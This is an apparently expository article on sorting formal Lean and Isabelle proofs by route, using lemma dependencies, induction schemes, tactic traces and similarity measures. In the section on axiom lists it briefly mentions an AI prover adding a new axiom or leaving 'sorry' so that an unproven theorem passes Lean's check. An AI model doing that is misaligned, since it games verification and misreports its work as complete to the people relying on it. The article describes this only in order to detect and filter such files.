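
Proofs may also contain steps that lead nowhere. Suppose we add this line to the proof of Gauss's sum:

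```
have h := Nat.exists_infinite_primes 5
```

One line of the proof establishes that some prime is at least 5, which the rest of the proof never uses. Lean accepts the proof, and the proof term contains a theorem about primes. A prover that tries several ideas in one script could easily leave such lines behind.

Reducing the term to normal form removes lemmas that appear only in unused steps. Nothing later refers to `h`, so eliminating that local name also removes its proof and the reference to primes. Nikolaou collects his constants after this simplification, so his lists shouldn't include such lemmas. The exception is Furstenberg's proof, where the program reached its step limit before it finished simplifying. The 88 direct premises he reports for that proof come from a partly simplified term and may include some lemmas from unused steps.

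Simplification doesn't remove steps that the proof uses but doesn't need. For example, if a proof swaps the two terms of a sum and later swaps them back, the lemma that justifies the swaps stays on the list.

### Direct premises and the dependency closure

To get the direct premises, we keep the library theorems and discard the definitions, types and notation. This shortens the list considerably. In the graph built by Li and colleagues, only about 1.3 million of the roughly 7.5 million links from theorems, or 18%, lead to other theorems.

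The filter lets through some bookkeeping, such as `Eq.trans` (if a = b and b = c, then a = c), which is the theorem Mathlib cites most often and appears in 58,686 declarations. Lean classes it as a theorem, just like the lemma about least prime factors that Euclid's proof depends on. The filter also discards some useful evidence. A proof that moves from natural numbers to real numbers will normally contain `Real`, which is a type rather than a theorem, so it is worth keeping definitions and types in a separate list.

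To compute the closure, we start with the constants in the proof, look up the statement and the proof or definition of each one, and add any new constants we find there. We repeat this until no new constants appear. The table gives the number of direct premises and the size of the closure for some of Nikolaou's proofs.

| Theorem | Proof | Direct premises | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many primes | Euclid's, base version | 33 | 5,435 |
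| Infinitely many primes | Euclid's, finer version | 38 | 3,920 |
| Infinitely many primes | Citing Mathlib's theorem | 20 | 3,667 |
| Infinitely many primes | Goldbach's | 39 | 6,145 |
| Infinitely many primes | Furstenberg's | 88 | 5,842 |
| Infinitely many primes | Divergence of the sum of 1/p | 8 | 16,247 |
| Square root of 2 | Tennenbaum's | 123 | 3,424 |
| Square root of 2 | Citing Mathlib's theorem | 41 | 11,930 |
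| Gauss's sum | Induction, finer version | 15 | 3,592 |
| Gauss's sum | Bernoulli numbers | 108 | 15,681 |

Even the induction proof with 15 direct premises depends on thousands of constants, because Mathlib's basic arithmetic is itself built on many earlier definitions and lemmas. The number of direct premises is a poor predictor of the size of the closure. Of all nineteen proofs, Tennenbaum's has the most direct premises and the smallest closure, while the proof from the divergence of the sum of 1/p has the fewest direct premises and the largest closure.

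A proof's direct premises depend on where authors have drawn the boundaries between lemmas. For example, the list for the proof that cites Mathlib's theorem about primes includes the name of that theorem, but the theorem's own proof is in the library and adds nothing to the list.

The closure also includes everything a cited result depends on, so small differences in how authors divide up their work may not change it. The two induction proofs of Gauss's sum that Nikolaou labels the same differ in their direct premises, but their closures are identical. This can happen when one proof cites a lemma directly and the other reaches it through something else that both use.

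Closures can still change a lot after a minor edit. The finer version of Euclid's proof has five more direct premises than the base version, but its closure has 1,515 fewer constants. Nikolaou notes that a lemma in the finer version brings in a different part of the library. That lemma relates a product to the product of the remaining factors, and a mathematician reading the proof would hardly notice it.

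A closure can also show a dependency that is not apparent from the direct premises. Nikolaou listed the Mathlib theorems that immediately imply each of his three results and searched the closures for them. He found that the proof from the divergence of the sum of 1/p depends on `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, Mathlib's own theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The path between them has six citations and includes a technical lemma about numbers with only small prime factors. The proof isn't circular, because Mathlib proves that theorem by Euclid's method without using the divergence result. But in Mathlib it isn't independent of Euclid's proof, which can't be seen from its eight direct premises alone.

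The closure doesn't show which lemmas are important. A lemma at the centre of the argument and one six citations away each count as one constant among thousands. The direct premises are easier to interpret, and a person can read through 33 names and pick out the ones that matter. It makes sense to extract both, since computing the closure takes little extra work once a program can read the direct constants.

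### Why the axiom list doesn't help

Lean can also report the axioms behind a theorem, through the command `#print axioms`. We might hope that this short list would distinguish elementary proofs from ones that use heavier machinery. It doesn't, because all nineteen of Nikolaou's proofs depend on the same three axioms:

- `propext`, which makes two statements equal if each implies the other;
- `Classical.choice`, which selects an element from any nonempty type;
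- `Quot.sound`, which makes related elements equal when we group them into classes.

Even the induction proof of Gauss's sum depends on `Classical.choice`, although the argument doesn't need it. Nikolaou explains that Mathlib's tactics and basic lemmas use the three axioms throughout, so nearly any proof written with them depends on all three.

Li and colleagues found that 23,226 declarations cite `propext` directly, but only 169 cite `Classical.choice` and 73 cite `Quot.sound`. These counts don't show that most of Mathlib's reasoning is constructive (that is, doesn't rely on classical principles such as choice), as they suggest, because a proof can use choice through any lemma it cites. They also write that all 308,129 declarations require the three axioms, which can't be right because 367 declarations in their graph cite nothing. To find out whether a proof needs choice, we would have to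 examine where the axiom enters.

The axiom list is still useful as a check before sorting. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the axiom list shows whether a theorem depends on `sorry` or on a new axiom that an AI prover has added to make its task easier. The sorter should remove files with either problem, because they don't contain complete proofs of the theorem.

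### Recording dependencies or minimising them

The Lean lists record what a proof used, which may be more than it needed. Alama and colleagues recorded dependencies in Coq and searched for the smallest sufficient set in Mizar, another proof assistant with a large library.

For Coq, they modified the system so that it reports dependencies as it runs. When Coq stores a new theorem, their code collects every name in the statement and the proof term. It also examines each tactic as the user typed it, as Coq expanded it, and as Coq executed it. Examining the tactics captures references that never reach the proof term, such as the unused theorem in the `Foo` example.

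Running the tracker on CoRN, a library of mathematics developed at Nijmegen, took about 40 minutes, roughly as long as Coq needs to check the library without tracking. The output accurately records what Coq did, so it includes any redundant lemmas that an automatic strategy used.

The method for Mizar does not depend on how the system works internally. Mizar checks each article in an environment of theorems, definitions and notation from other articles, usually far more than the article needs. Alama and colleagues split the articles into pieces with one theorem or definition each. For each piece, they removed items from the environment and reran Mizar, using a binary search to find a smallest list of items with which Mizar still accepted the piece.

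Extracting dependencies from Mizar first required separating items that authors had bundled together. If one block defines two functions, f and g, and a theorem uses only f, Mizar can't check the theorem without the whole block, so the theorem appears to depend on g as well. Splitting the block removes this false dependency. The same problem arises when one line declares the types of several variables, because a theorem that uses only one of them can seem to depend on the concepts used in the other variables' types.

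Minimisation took about a day for the first 100 articles of Mizar's library, with some articles taking several hours. Those 100 articles contained 9,553 items, about as many as CoRN's 9,462. These timings are from 2011 and a modern computer would be faster, but the method still has to recheck each proof many times. *mizar-items* (Alama, 2011), a short description of the software, describes the approach as brute force and says that it needed shortcuts to run at a tolerable speed.

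The minimised Mizar lists average about 74 dependencies per item, compared with 19 in the Coq data. The Mizar lists include notation and automatic type rules, which the Coq tracker mostly leaves out, and the two libraries also differ in content and style. We therefore can't use these averages to measure how much redundancy minimisation removes.

The smallest list of lemmas also depends on the checker. Mizar fills in small gaps automatically, so the list omits any lemma that Mizar can check the proof without, even if the author cited it deliberately. If either of two lemmas would be enough, which one remains depends on the order in which the program tries to remove them.

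This is a serious problem for classifying routes. If we remove a lemma from a Lean script and rerun it, a tactic such as `simp` may reach the goal by different steps. The minimised list would then describe a proof that the AI system didn't write. Recording dependencies and then removing unused steps seems the better default. Minimisation could still help when two proofs' lists differ by only a few lemmas. If both proofs still check without those lemmas, the difference was probably redundant.

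Alama also distinguishes between what a specific proof needs and what a theorem needs across all its possible proofs. He describes the second question as the long-term goal, but works on the first because he has to start from particular formal texts. For classifying proofs, the first question is the goal itself, because what a theorem needs is the same for all of its proofs and can't distinguish between them.

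### What Isabelle records

Isabelle normally doesn't keep a complete proof term. Its kernel represents a theorem as a value that only its inference rules can create, so Isabelle can discard the individual steps after carrying them out. By default, it does keep the names of the stored theorems that contributed to the result. The command `thm_deps` lists the ones that a theorem uses directly, which correspond roughly to the direct premises in Lean. Following those names recursively gives a closure.

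This record has an advantage over a raw Lean term because the final theorem's dependencies leave out the lemmas behind any intermediate fact that an author proves but never uses.

A user can also tell Isabelle to keep full proof terms. These contain each inference and the values that the proof substitutes into each lemma, so they also show where the proof applies each lemma. A signature of lemma names doesn't need that much detail, and full proof terms take much more time and memory to produce. Alama and colleagues mention earlier work that extracted dependencies from Isabelle's low-level proof objects, but its main purpose was to recheck proofs in other systems.

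Isabelle scripts can be more informative than the list of names, especially when they use Sledgehammer. This tool selects a few hundred lemmas that may be relevant to a goal and passes them to external automatic provers. If one of them succeeds, Sledgehammer produces a command that Isabelle can check for itself. Here is the last step of Euclid's proof, in the form that such a script might take:

```
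lemma
  fixes q P :: nat
  assumes "prime q" "q dvd P" "q dvd P + 1"
  shows False
proof -
  have "q dvd 1"
    using assms(2,3) by (metis dvd_add_right_iff)
  then show False
    using assms(1) by (metis nat_dvd_1_iff_1 not_prime_1)
qed
```

The symbol `dvd` means "divides", and `metis` is a tactic that searches for a proof from the facts listed after it. The script states the intermediate result, that q divides 1, and names the library facts used in each step. One is that if q divides P, it divides P + 1 exactly when it divides 1. The others are that 1 is the only natural number that divides 1, and that 1 is not prime. A dependency list might contain the same three names, but it wouldn't show the steps or which facts each step used.

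Many Isabelle proofs lack this structure. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues examined the 64,497 lemmas in the Archive as of April 2015 and found that 48,755 of them (76%) had proofs with no structured commands. They also ran Sledgehammer on 6,934 goals from 128 randomly chosen files. With each of four external provers, it produced a working one-line proof for just under half of the goals. Also allowing structured proofs raised the success rates by only 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. So a successful Sledgehammer run usually gives the sorter some lemma names but no intermediate steps.

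Blanchette and colleagues also had to choose between direct premises and closures when they measured proof sizes. They pointed out that a simple corollary will seem to have a trivial proof even if it depends on a large result, so they followed an earlier study and counted the lines of a proof together with those of every lemma it depends on, directly or indirectly.

### Why names don't match across the two systems

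Signatures from Lean and Isabelle can't be compared name by name, most obviously because the libraries use different names for the same facts. The lemma that splits the last term off a sum is `Finset.sum_range_succ` in Lean, and its closest counterpart in Isabelle is `sum.lessThan_Suc`. Two proofs of Gauss's sum by the same induction could therefore have no names in common.

A dictionary matching Lean lemmas to Isabelle lemmas would help, but a simple list of pairs wouldn't be enough. A result may be one lemma in one library and three in the other, or it may be stated for all rings in one and only for integers in the other. An Isabelle name can also refer to a list of theorems.

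Lean and Isabelle also record dependencies differently. In Isabelle, a definition produces an equation that counts as a theorem, and a proof that unfolds the definition normally cites it. Lean can unfold a definition while checking a proof, without citing any theorem. Lean also places type-class instances in the proof term as constants, while Isabelle handles most of this information through its types. The same argument can therefore add a definition's equation to the Isabelle record and an instance to the Lean record, with no counterpart for either.

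Nikolaou mentions research that aligns concepts across libraries by matching definitions with similar properties. This could supply part of a dictionary for common definitions, but lemmas that break a proof into different steps would still need separate treatment. When a batch contains proofs from both systems, grouping the Lean and Isabelle proofs separately is more reliable. A mathematician can then read one proof from each group and decide which Lean and Isabelle groups share a route.

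## Reading induction schemes and tactics

Besides lemmas, a list of constants from a proof contains the induction schemes the proof uses and the names its tactics add. A sorter can misread both, because several induction schemes can express the same descent argument, and a single call to `ring` can add about two dozen theorems unrelated to the route.

### Finding the induction in a proof

When a user defines a type, Lean generates a recursor, a constant that expresses the type's induction principle. The recursor for natural numbers is `Nat.rec`. It takes a statement about an arbitrary number (called the motive), a proof for 0, and a proof of the step from n to n + 1, and produces a proof for every number. Lean stores recursors as a separate kind of constant, so a program can pick them out of a proof term without a list of names.

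Many recursors don't perform induction. Lean defines "and", "or", "there exists" and equality as types with their own recursors, but these types aren't recursive, so their recursors supply no induction hypothesis. A proof that only splits into cases for 0 and the positive numbers uses `Nat.casesOn`, which Lean builds from `Nat.rec` without using the induction hypothesis. The sorter should therefore check that the step uses its induction hypothesis.

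A proof can also take its induction from a library theorem. `Nat.strongRecOn` provides strong induction, `Nat.le_induction` starts from a number other than 0, and `Finset.induction_on` builds up a finite set one element at a time. Even the `induction` tactic, when used on natural numbers, normally goes through `Nat.recAux`, a wrapper around `Nat.rec` that writes the cases in ordinary notation. A program can recognise most of these theorems by their shape, because each one concludes that an arbitrary statement holds and has at least one premise of the form "if the statement holds for some objects, it holds for another".

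In Isabelle, the induction rule is often visible in the script. The command `proof (induction n rule: less_induct)` starts a strong induction. If the script doesn't name a rule, Isabelle uses one based on the type of `n`, such as `nat.induct` for natural numbers. Isabelle also generates a rule for each user-defined recursive function, with one induction hypothesis for each recursive call. The older method `induct` works like `induction` but labels the hypotheses differently, so a classification can treat the two as the same method.

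To find induction, it is better to look in the proof term itself, after unfolding the lemmas proved in the same file. The dependency closure doesn't help. Lean defines the addition of natural numbers by recursion, so the closure of any theorem that adds two of them contains `Nat.rec`. The library also proves basic facts such as a + b = b + a by induction. Euclid's proof therefore has induction throughout its closure, although his argument uses none.

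An induction's motive is usually a better guide to the proof route than the name of its scheme. Goldbach's proof relies on an identity: the product of the first n Fermat numbers is 2 less than the next one. A proof of this identity in the file will probably use ordinary induction. A spelled-out version of Euclid's proof might also use ordinary induction, to show that each of n numbers divides their product. Both terms would then contain the same scheme, but the motive would be an equation about Fermat numbers in Goldbach's proof and a statement about divisibility in Euclid's.

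The motive also shows how central the induction is to a proof. It is the theorem itself in the inductive proof of Gauss's sum, but only a supporting fact in the two proofs about primes, and a mathematician might summarise either of those without mentioning induction.

### One descent written three ways

The parity proof about the square root of 2 shows how little the scheme's name can mean. Suppose that a file already contains a lemma called `descend`, which states that if a² = 2b² and b is not 0, there is a smaller number c, also not 0, with b² = 2c². The lemma takes c to be half of a. Here are three ways to finish the proof:

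```
theorem strong (a b : ℕ) (h : a ^ 2 = 2 * b ^ 2) : b = 0 := by
  induction b using Nat.strongRecOn generalizing a with
  | ind b ih =>
    by_contra hb
    obtain ⟨c, hc, hc0, hlt⟩ := descend h hb
    exact hc0 (ih c hlt b hc)

theorem recursive (a b : ℕ) (h : a ^ 2 = 2 * b ^ 2) : b = 0 := by
  by_contra hb
  obtain ⟨c, hc, hc0, hlt⟩ := descend h hb
  exact hc0 (recursive b c hc)
termination_by b

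theorem minimal (a b : ℕ) (h : a ^ 2 = 2 * b ^ 2) : b = 0 := by
  classical
  by_contra hb
  have bad : ∃ n : ℕ, n ≠ 0 ∧ ∃ m : ℕ, m ^ 2 = 2 * n ^ 2 :=
    ⟨b, hb, a, h⟩
  obtain ⟨h0, m, hm⟩ := Nat.find_spec bad
  obtain ⟨c, hc, hc0, hlt⟩ := descend hm h0
  exact Nat.find_min bad hlt ⟨hc0, Nat.find bad, hc⟩
```

The proof `strong` assumes the theorem for every number below b and applies that assumption to c. The proof `recursive` applies the theorem to c while still proving it. Lean allows this because the last line specifies b as the quantity that shrinks and Lean can confirm that c is less than b. The proof `minimal` takes the smallest nonzero b that has a solution and uses `descend` to find a smaller one, which contradicts the choice of b.

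| Proof | Trace of the induction | Statement involved |
|---|---|---|
| `strong` | `Nat.strongRecOn` | For every a, if a² = 2b² then b = 0 |
| `recursive` | `WellFounded.fix` or a variant, often in an auxiliary definition, with a proof that c < b | The same, but with a, b and the equation packed into one argument |
| `minimal` | `Nat.find`, `Nat.find_spec` and `Nat.find_min` | b is not 0, and a² = 2b² for some a |

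The three schemes are equivalent, although their traces have no names in common and only the script of `strong` contains the `induction` tactic. Lean builds `Nat.strongRecOn` from well-founded recursion, and the statement in `minimal` is the negation of the one in `strong`. The sorter can give all three proofs the same entry by recording the quantity that shrinks, the ordering in which it shrinks, and the statement, negated if the proof looks for a smallest counterexample.

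Isabelle offers similar choices. Besides `less_induct`, its library has the rule `infinite_descent`, under which a statement holds for every number if each counterexample leads to a smaller one. An author can also pick the smallest counterexample with the operator `LEAST`. Isabelle has no direct equivalent of `recursive`, because its proofs can't cite the theorem they are proving.

This common form still doesn't separate every pair of routes. Tennenbaum's proof also shows by descent that b must be 0, so its entry could be identical to the parity proof's. But the parity proof applies the induction hypothesis to half of a, while Tennenbaum's applies it to a − b. That value is an argument of the induction hypothesis in the proof term, so a program can record it too.

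Nikolaou wrote the parity proof only by strong induction, so his study has no scores for the three versions above. The nearest comparison is between his two inductive proofs of Gauss's sum, a base proof and a version that calls `Nat.rec`. They have the same closure, and every direct premise of the `Nat.rec` version is also in the base proof, but their normal forms have a similarity of only 0.69. The different recursor is unlikely to be the only cause, because the `Nat.rec` version also moves the induction step into a lemma, and its normal form has 1,514 nodes, compared with 862 for the base proof.

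### What each tactic leaves behind

Some tactics apply a lemma that the author names. `exact` supplies a proof directly, `apply` uses a lemma to reduce the goal to its premises, and `rw` rewrites with an equation. The named lemma appears in the proof term and is good evidence of the route. With `rw`, the term also contains general facts about equality, such as `congrArg`, which are not good evidence because any rewriting step may need them.

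Other tactics select lemmas automatically or replace them with a calculation. The table shows what the most common of these tactics leave behind in Lean and Isabelle.

| Tactic | What it leaves | What a sorter can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Lean `simp` | The lemmas it applied, joined by general facts about equality | Which simplifications the step needed |
| Lean `ring` | Lemmas from `Mathlib.Tactic.Ring` about combining polynomials | That the two sides agree after rearrangement |
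| Lean `omega` | Facts from `Lean.Omega` and lists of coefficients | That some linear facts about whole numbers contradict each other |
| Lean `nlinarith` | Products of inequalities, their weights and an algebraic check | Which inequalities it combined |
| Lean `decide` | A general lemma and an algorithm for testing the statement | That the test succeeded |
| Isabelle `simp` | The rewrite rules that contributed to the result | Which simplifications the step needed |
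| Isabelle `auto` | Simplification rules mixed with logical rules | Which facts it used, but not for which part of the goal |
| Isabelle `metis` | The facts it used, with general lemmas for logical search | Which facts were enough, but not a readable argument |

When Lean's `simp` uses a lemma that is true by definition, the proof term does not record the lemma, because the kernel can check the step without it. The variant `simp?` prints a list of the lemmas it used, which can include ones missing from the proof term. Most of the lemmas that `simp` uses are routine, such as n + 0 = n, but sometimes `simp` carries out the main step of the proof. It therefore makes sense to list its lemmas separately from those the author named.

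The tactic `nlinarith` leaves a certificate, which is data that lets Lean confirm the result without repeating the search. To prove 2ab ≤ a² + b², the tactic assumes the opposite, a² + b² < 2ab, and adds the inequality (a − b)² ≥ 0. The terms cancel, leaving the contradiction 0 < 0. The certificate lists the inequalities the tactic combined and the weight of each, and Lean checks the cancellation with the same algebra as `ring`. Here the certificate contains the idea of the proof, since anyone who finds (a − b)² in it can reconstruct the argument. The idea is much harder to recognise in a certificate with a dozen products and large weights.

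A proof by `decide` has the least to read. If we use it to prove that 7 is prime, the kernel runs a primality test and confirms that it returns `true`. The proof term names the test but doesn't list its steps. We can label this route a finite check.

### How much tactics change a proof term

In Nikolaou's study, these traces are often larger than the argument itself. His base proof of Gauss's sum, which ends with `ring`, has a term of 862 nodes. The finer version, which doesn't use `ring`, has a script more than twice as long but a term of only 201 nodes. The base proof has 37 direct premises and the finer version has 15. They share 12, a Jaccard similarity of 0.30. The base proof's other 25 premises come mostly from automation, although both proofs take the same mathematical steps.

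The effect is larger in the proofs about the square root of 2. The split version rearranges the base proof's descent, but their raw terms have a similarity of only 0.04 because the base term contains the `nlinarith` certificates in full, while the split version keeps them in auxiliary lemmas. The base term has 6,385 nodes and the split term has 154. Tennenbaum's proof uses a different descent, yet its raw term, with 5,695 nodes, is much closer to the base term, with a similarity of 0.65.

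Normalising the terms, with the auxiliary lemmas unfolded, corrects this. The split version's similarity to the base rises to 0.82, and the similarity of Tennenbaum's proof falls to 0.56. But Tennenbaum's proof is still closer to the base than the finer version of the parity argument, which scores 0.42. Normalisation can also lower the similarity of two proofs that use the same idea, as it does for the two inductive proofs of Gauss's sum, whose score falls from 0.94 to 0.69.

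These results suggest that, before comparing terms or premises, the sorter should remove names that belong to a tactic's internal machinery, such as those in `Mathlib.Tactic.Ring` and `Lean.Omega`, and record only that the proof used `ring` or `omega`. This won't remove everything a tactic adds, because tactics also cite ordinary library lemmas. The inequalities that `nlinarith` combined are worth keeping, since they may be the only trace of the proof's main idea.

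### Tactic sequences as signatures

A proof term doesn't record which tactics produced it, so their names have to come from the script. For the proof of Gauss's sum shown earlier, the sequence is `induction`, `simp`, `rw`, `ring`. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) treats a tactic as a function from one proof state to another, where a proof state consists of the remaining goals and the assumptions available for each. A proof is then a sequence of tactics that leads from the theorem's initial state to a state with no goals.

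Different sequences of tactics can have the same effect, such as `rw [mul_add, ih]` and `rw [mul_add]` followed by `rw [ih]`. Both normally lead from the same state to the same state, and their proof terms are almost identical because Lean carries out the combined command as two rewrites. However, if the first rewrite already makes the two sides of the goal equal, Lean closes the goal after `rw [mul_add]` and the separate `rw [ih]` fails. The framework of Olejniczak and colleagues represents each sequence of tactics by its own arrow between statements, so these would be two different arrows. Classifying proofs by their command sequences would therefore count a difference that has nothing to do with the argument.

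Every proof of a theorem has the same start and end states, so comparing only those cannot distinguish proof routes. The states in between are more informative. Two versions of the parity proof should both reach a state that contains b² = 2c², however many commands they take to get there. Combined commands skip some states, so the sorter should look for states that two proofs share rather than require the full lists to match. This works less well with automation, since `nlinarith` can close a difficult goal in one step, without intermediate states.

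The order of the states can matter as well. A tactic may discard information that a later tactic can't recover. In one of Olejniczak and colleagues' examples, a tactic turns x > 1 into x > 0. But if a proof splits into two independent goals, it doesn't matter which one the author proves first. The sorter should therefore compare the order of steps within each goal and ignore the order of independent goals.

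AI-generated proofs may also begin with steps that aren't part of the prover's argument. Olejniczak and colleagues show that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate on a theorem can change drastically when they replace the statement with an equivalent one. To reduce this effect, they run a prover on several rewritten versions of each theorem. Adding the rewriting steps to the start of a proof of a rewritten version makes it a proof of the original. Two proofs produced this way could differ only in these opening steps, so the sorter should ignore them.

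### Isabelle automation and Gödel's ontological argument

*Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller, 2026) examines in unusual detail what automation leaves in Isabelle proofs, using Kurt Gödel's ontological argument as its subject. The argument derives the existence of a God-like being from axioms about "positive" properties. It uses modal logic, a logic of necessity and possibility that can be interpreted in terms of possible worlds. Benzmüller and Dana Scott had formalised several variants in Isabelle, with proofs found by automation. A Lean version also exists, with proofs written out explicitly.

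Benzmüller wanted to know whether any of the proofs relied on an expression that the modal logic cannot state, such as a name for a particular world. He turned on full proof recording in Isabelle and collected the expressions that each proof substitutes for variables of the relevant types. The 427 facts in the Isabelle version contain 48,222 such substitutions. After he excluded those that belong to the machinery of the proof methods, 1,961 remained. The Lean version has 252.

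Even after this filtering, 114 of the Isabelle facts contained an expression that his program couldn't approve. In almost all of them, `metis` or `smt` (a tactic that replays proofs from external solvers) had introduced terms for objects that must exist. One proof by `blast`, another automatic tactic, used a library predicate about lists to stand for a property that everything has. A sorter who included that predicate in the signature might conclude that Gödel's argument involves lists. None of these expressions was necessary, because each of the 114 facts also has an explicit proof that the program approves.

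The results depend heavily on which substitutions count. With an earlier version of his filter, Benzmüller found only 24 such facts instead of 114. He acknowledges that the boundary between an argument and its machinery is a judgement that nobody has independently validated. The record is also incomplete, because even with full recording on, Isabelle discarded 102,656 smaller derivations, including many of the simplifier's routine steps.

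He also compared the axioms behind each result. These are the premises of Gödel's argument, not Mathlib's three standard axioms, and both systems use the same names for them. The two systems' proofs of UniqueEss3, a lemma about essences, rely on different axioms. An essence of x is a property of x that necessarily implies every other property x has. The Lean proof applies this definition to the property of being identical to x, so anything with the essence must be x. In the variant that adds a condition to Gödel's definition of essence, this proof requires none of Gödel's axioms.

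Isabelle's `auto` proved the same lemma from modal collapse, the theorem that everything true is necessarily true. That theorem depends on several axioms, including the axiom that any combination of positive properties is itself positive. The two proofs seem to take different routes, because the Lean proof follows from a definition and the Isabelle proof follows from one of the most disputed consequences of Gödel's argument. The difference was visible in the axioms they depend on.

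Benzmüller's proofs of modal collapse are another example. In a variant where Gödel's axioms allow only one possible world, his Lean proof derives modal collapse from that fact. His Isabelle proof also uses the existence of a God-like being in every world, so it needs the axiom about combining positive properties. These are less clearly separate routes, because the Isabelle proof also relies on the lemma behind the one-world result.

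Two proofs can depend on different axioms because their authors made different assumptions, not only because of automation. In the Lean version, 42 results depend on the axiom about combining properties, but only 33 of the same results depend on it in the original Isabelle version. For the other nine, Benzmüller and Scott assumed that a God-like being possibly exists, while the Lean version proves it. Someone classifying proofs should therefore check what each author assumed before treating a difference in axioms as a difference in route.

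## Measuring similarity and grouping proofs

Once each proof has a cleaned list of what it uses, sorting the proofs requires a formula to score how similar two lists are and a rule to group the proofs by those scores. Nikolaou compares nineteen formulas in his own checker and eighteen in Lean. The ones that matter most here compare lists of lemmas, and the main alternatives compare whole proof terms.

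### Jaccard similarity

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In Lean, Euclid's proof has 33 direct premises and Goldbach's has 39. Their similarity is 0.36, so they share 19 premises. The two lists together then contain 33 + 39 − 19 = 53 different theorems, and 19/53 is about 0.36.

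The same formula works on dependency closures. In Nikolaou's checker, these are small enough to analyse by hand. The closure has 13 items for Euclid's proof, 17 for Goldbach's and 23 for Furstenberg's. Similarity to Euclid's proof is 0.429 for Goldbach's and 0.333 for Furstenberg's, which is the order Nikolaou expected.

We can work out the overlap from these scores. If Euclid's and Goldbach's closures share s dependencies, the score is s/(13 + 17 − s), which equals 0.429 when s is 9. For Furstenberg's proof, the score is s/(13 + 23 − s), which equals 0.333 when s is also 9. Euclid's proof therefore shares 9 dependencies with each of the other two. Furstenberg's ranks lower only because it has 14 other dependencies, while Goldbach's has 8.

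The remaining pairs follow the same pattern. Nikolaou lists the scores between all five proofs, and they imply that any two proofs by different routes share nine items. Two of these are the lemmas about least factors that every proof cites, and the rest are presumably basic definitions and facts. So on this test set, closure similarity reflects the extra background that Furstenberg's proof needs, not any special similarity between Goldbach's argument and Euclid's.

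Dividing by the size of the smaller closure would remove the effect of the extra background. But Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs would then both score 9/13, or 0.69, against Euclid's, so the measure couldn't rank them.

### Dependency graphs and subject areas

A closure is also a graph, with an arrow from each item to everything it uses directly. Graph edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another. It is usually very hard to compute because a program has to consider many ways of matching the nodes. *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes* (Limmer and Kriege, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case quickly) even when both graphs are simple paths with labels.

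Lemma names avoid this difficulty. Nikolaou matches a node only with the node of the same name, so he just has to count what appears in one graph and not the other:

distance = (unshared nodes + unshared arrows) / (nodes and arrows of A + nodes and arrows of B)

The similarity is 1 minus this distance. The arrows add little information beyond the sets themselves, because a library lemma has the same outgoing arrows in every closure that contains it. In effect, the formula compares the two sets again, with more weight on items that use many others. It also produces higher scores than Jaccard for the same overlap, because the denominator counts shared items twice. If two sets of 100 items have 50 in common, their Jaccard similarity is 0.33, but this kind of formula gives 0.50, so the two measures need different cut-offs.

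Earth mover's distance compares the areas of mathematics that the lemmas come from. Imagine each proof as a kilogram of earth spread over a tree of subjects, with a share for each lemma. The distance is the least work needed to move one proof's earth into the other's arrangement. On a tree there is a simple formula for it, which *Sublinear Time Algorithms for Earth Mover's Distance* (2009) derives:

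EMD(p, q) = Σ w(e) · |p(Tₑ) − q(Tₑ)|

The sum runs over the edges of the tree. Removing edge e splits the tree into two pieces. Tₑ is one of them, and p(Tₑ) and q(Tₑ) are the amounts of earth the two proofs have in it. The difference between these amounts must cross e, and each unit that crosses adds w(e) to the sum.

In his checker, Nikolaou gave each lemma codes from the Mathematics Subject Classification. In the code 11A51, for example, 11 stands for number theory and 11A for elementary number theory. The codes form a tree whose edges have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4 at its three levels. All five lemmas that Euclid's proof cites have codes under 11A. Goldbach's proof cites six lemmas: four under 11A, one in combinatorics (the pigeonhole principle) and one in logic (a rewriting rule).

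One third of the earth therefore has to move out of number theory. It crosses two top-level edges, one on the way out and one on the way in, which adds 2/3 to the total, and two middle-level edges, which add 1/3. Movements at the lowest level add another 0.217, bringing the total to 1.217. Dividing this by 3.5, the greatest possible distance on this tree, gives the two proofs a distance of 0.348 and a similarity of 0.652.

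In Lean, Nikolaou replaces the hand-assigned codes with Mathlib's module hierarchy, in which `Mathlib.NumberTheory` and `Mathlib.Topology` are separate branches. To compute the earth mover's distance, Nikolaou distributes each proof's mass over the constants it uses directly. Each step down the hierarchy adds half as much distance as the step above it.

### Trees and compression

Tree edit distance compares proof terms, drawn as trees, rather than the lists. *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing* (Paaßen, 2018) defines it as the smallest number of node deletions, insertions and replacements that turn one tree into the other. Nikolaou divides this number by the total number of nodes in the two trees. Two trees with the same shape but no names in common therefore still have a similarity of 0.5, since replacing every node of one gives the other.

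Intermediate scores are therefore hard to interpret. In Nikolaou's checker, the raw term of Euclid's direct proof has a similarity of 0.512 to the lemma-based version, 0.500 to Goldbach's proof and 0.514 to Furstenberg's. Comparing normal forms raises the first score to 1.000, but Furstenberg's proof (0.552) is still closer to Euclid's than Goldbach's is (0.512). When both trees are very large, as in most of the proofs about the square root of 2, Nikolaou uses a faster approximation that counts small patterns of neighbouring nodes.

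Compression distance treats proofs as strings of text. If C(x) is the size of x after compression, the distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where xy is x followed by y. If y largely repeats x, the compressor needs little extra space for it and the distance is small. Real compressors only approximate this ideal. In the experiments in *Clustering by compression*, the programs gzip and bzip2 sometimes produced distances above 1, which would be similarities below 0. Nikolaou's results show an error at the other end of the scale. The direct and lemma-based versions of Euclid's proof have identical normal forms in his checker, yet they score 0.930 instead of 1.

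### Results for the Lean proofs

The next table gives each measure's average similarity to the base proofs, grouped by the labels Nikolaou had assigned. He averaged the scores of proofs with the same label within each theorem, then averaged over the three theorems. The last column counts the theorems for which the averages fall in the expected order of same, similar and dissimilar.

| Measure | Same | Finer | Similar | Dissimilar | Theorems in order |
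|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard on closures | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Graph edit distance | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 3 |
| Jaccard on direct premises | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 2 |
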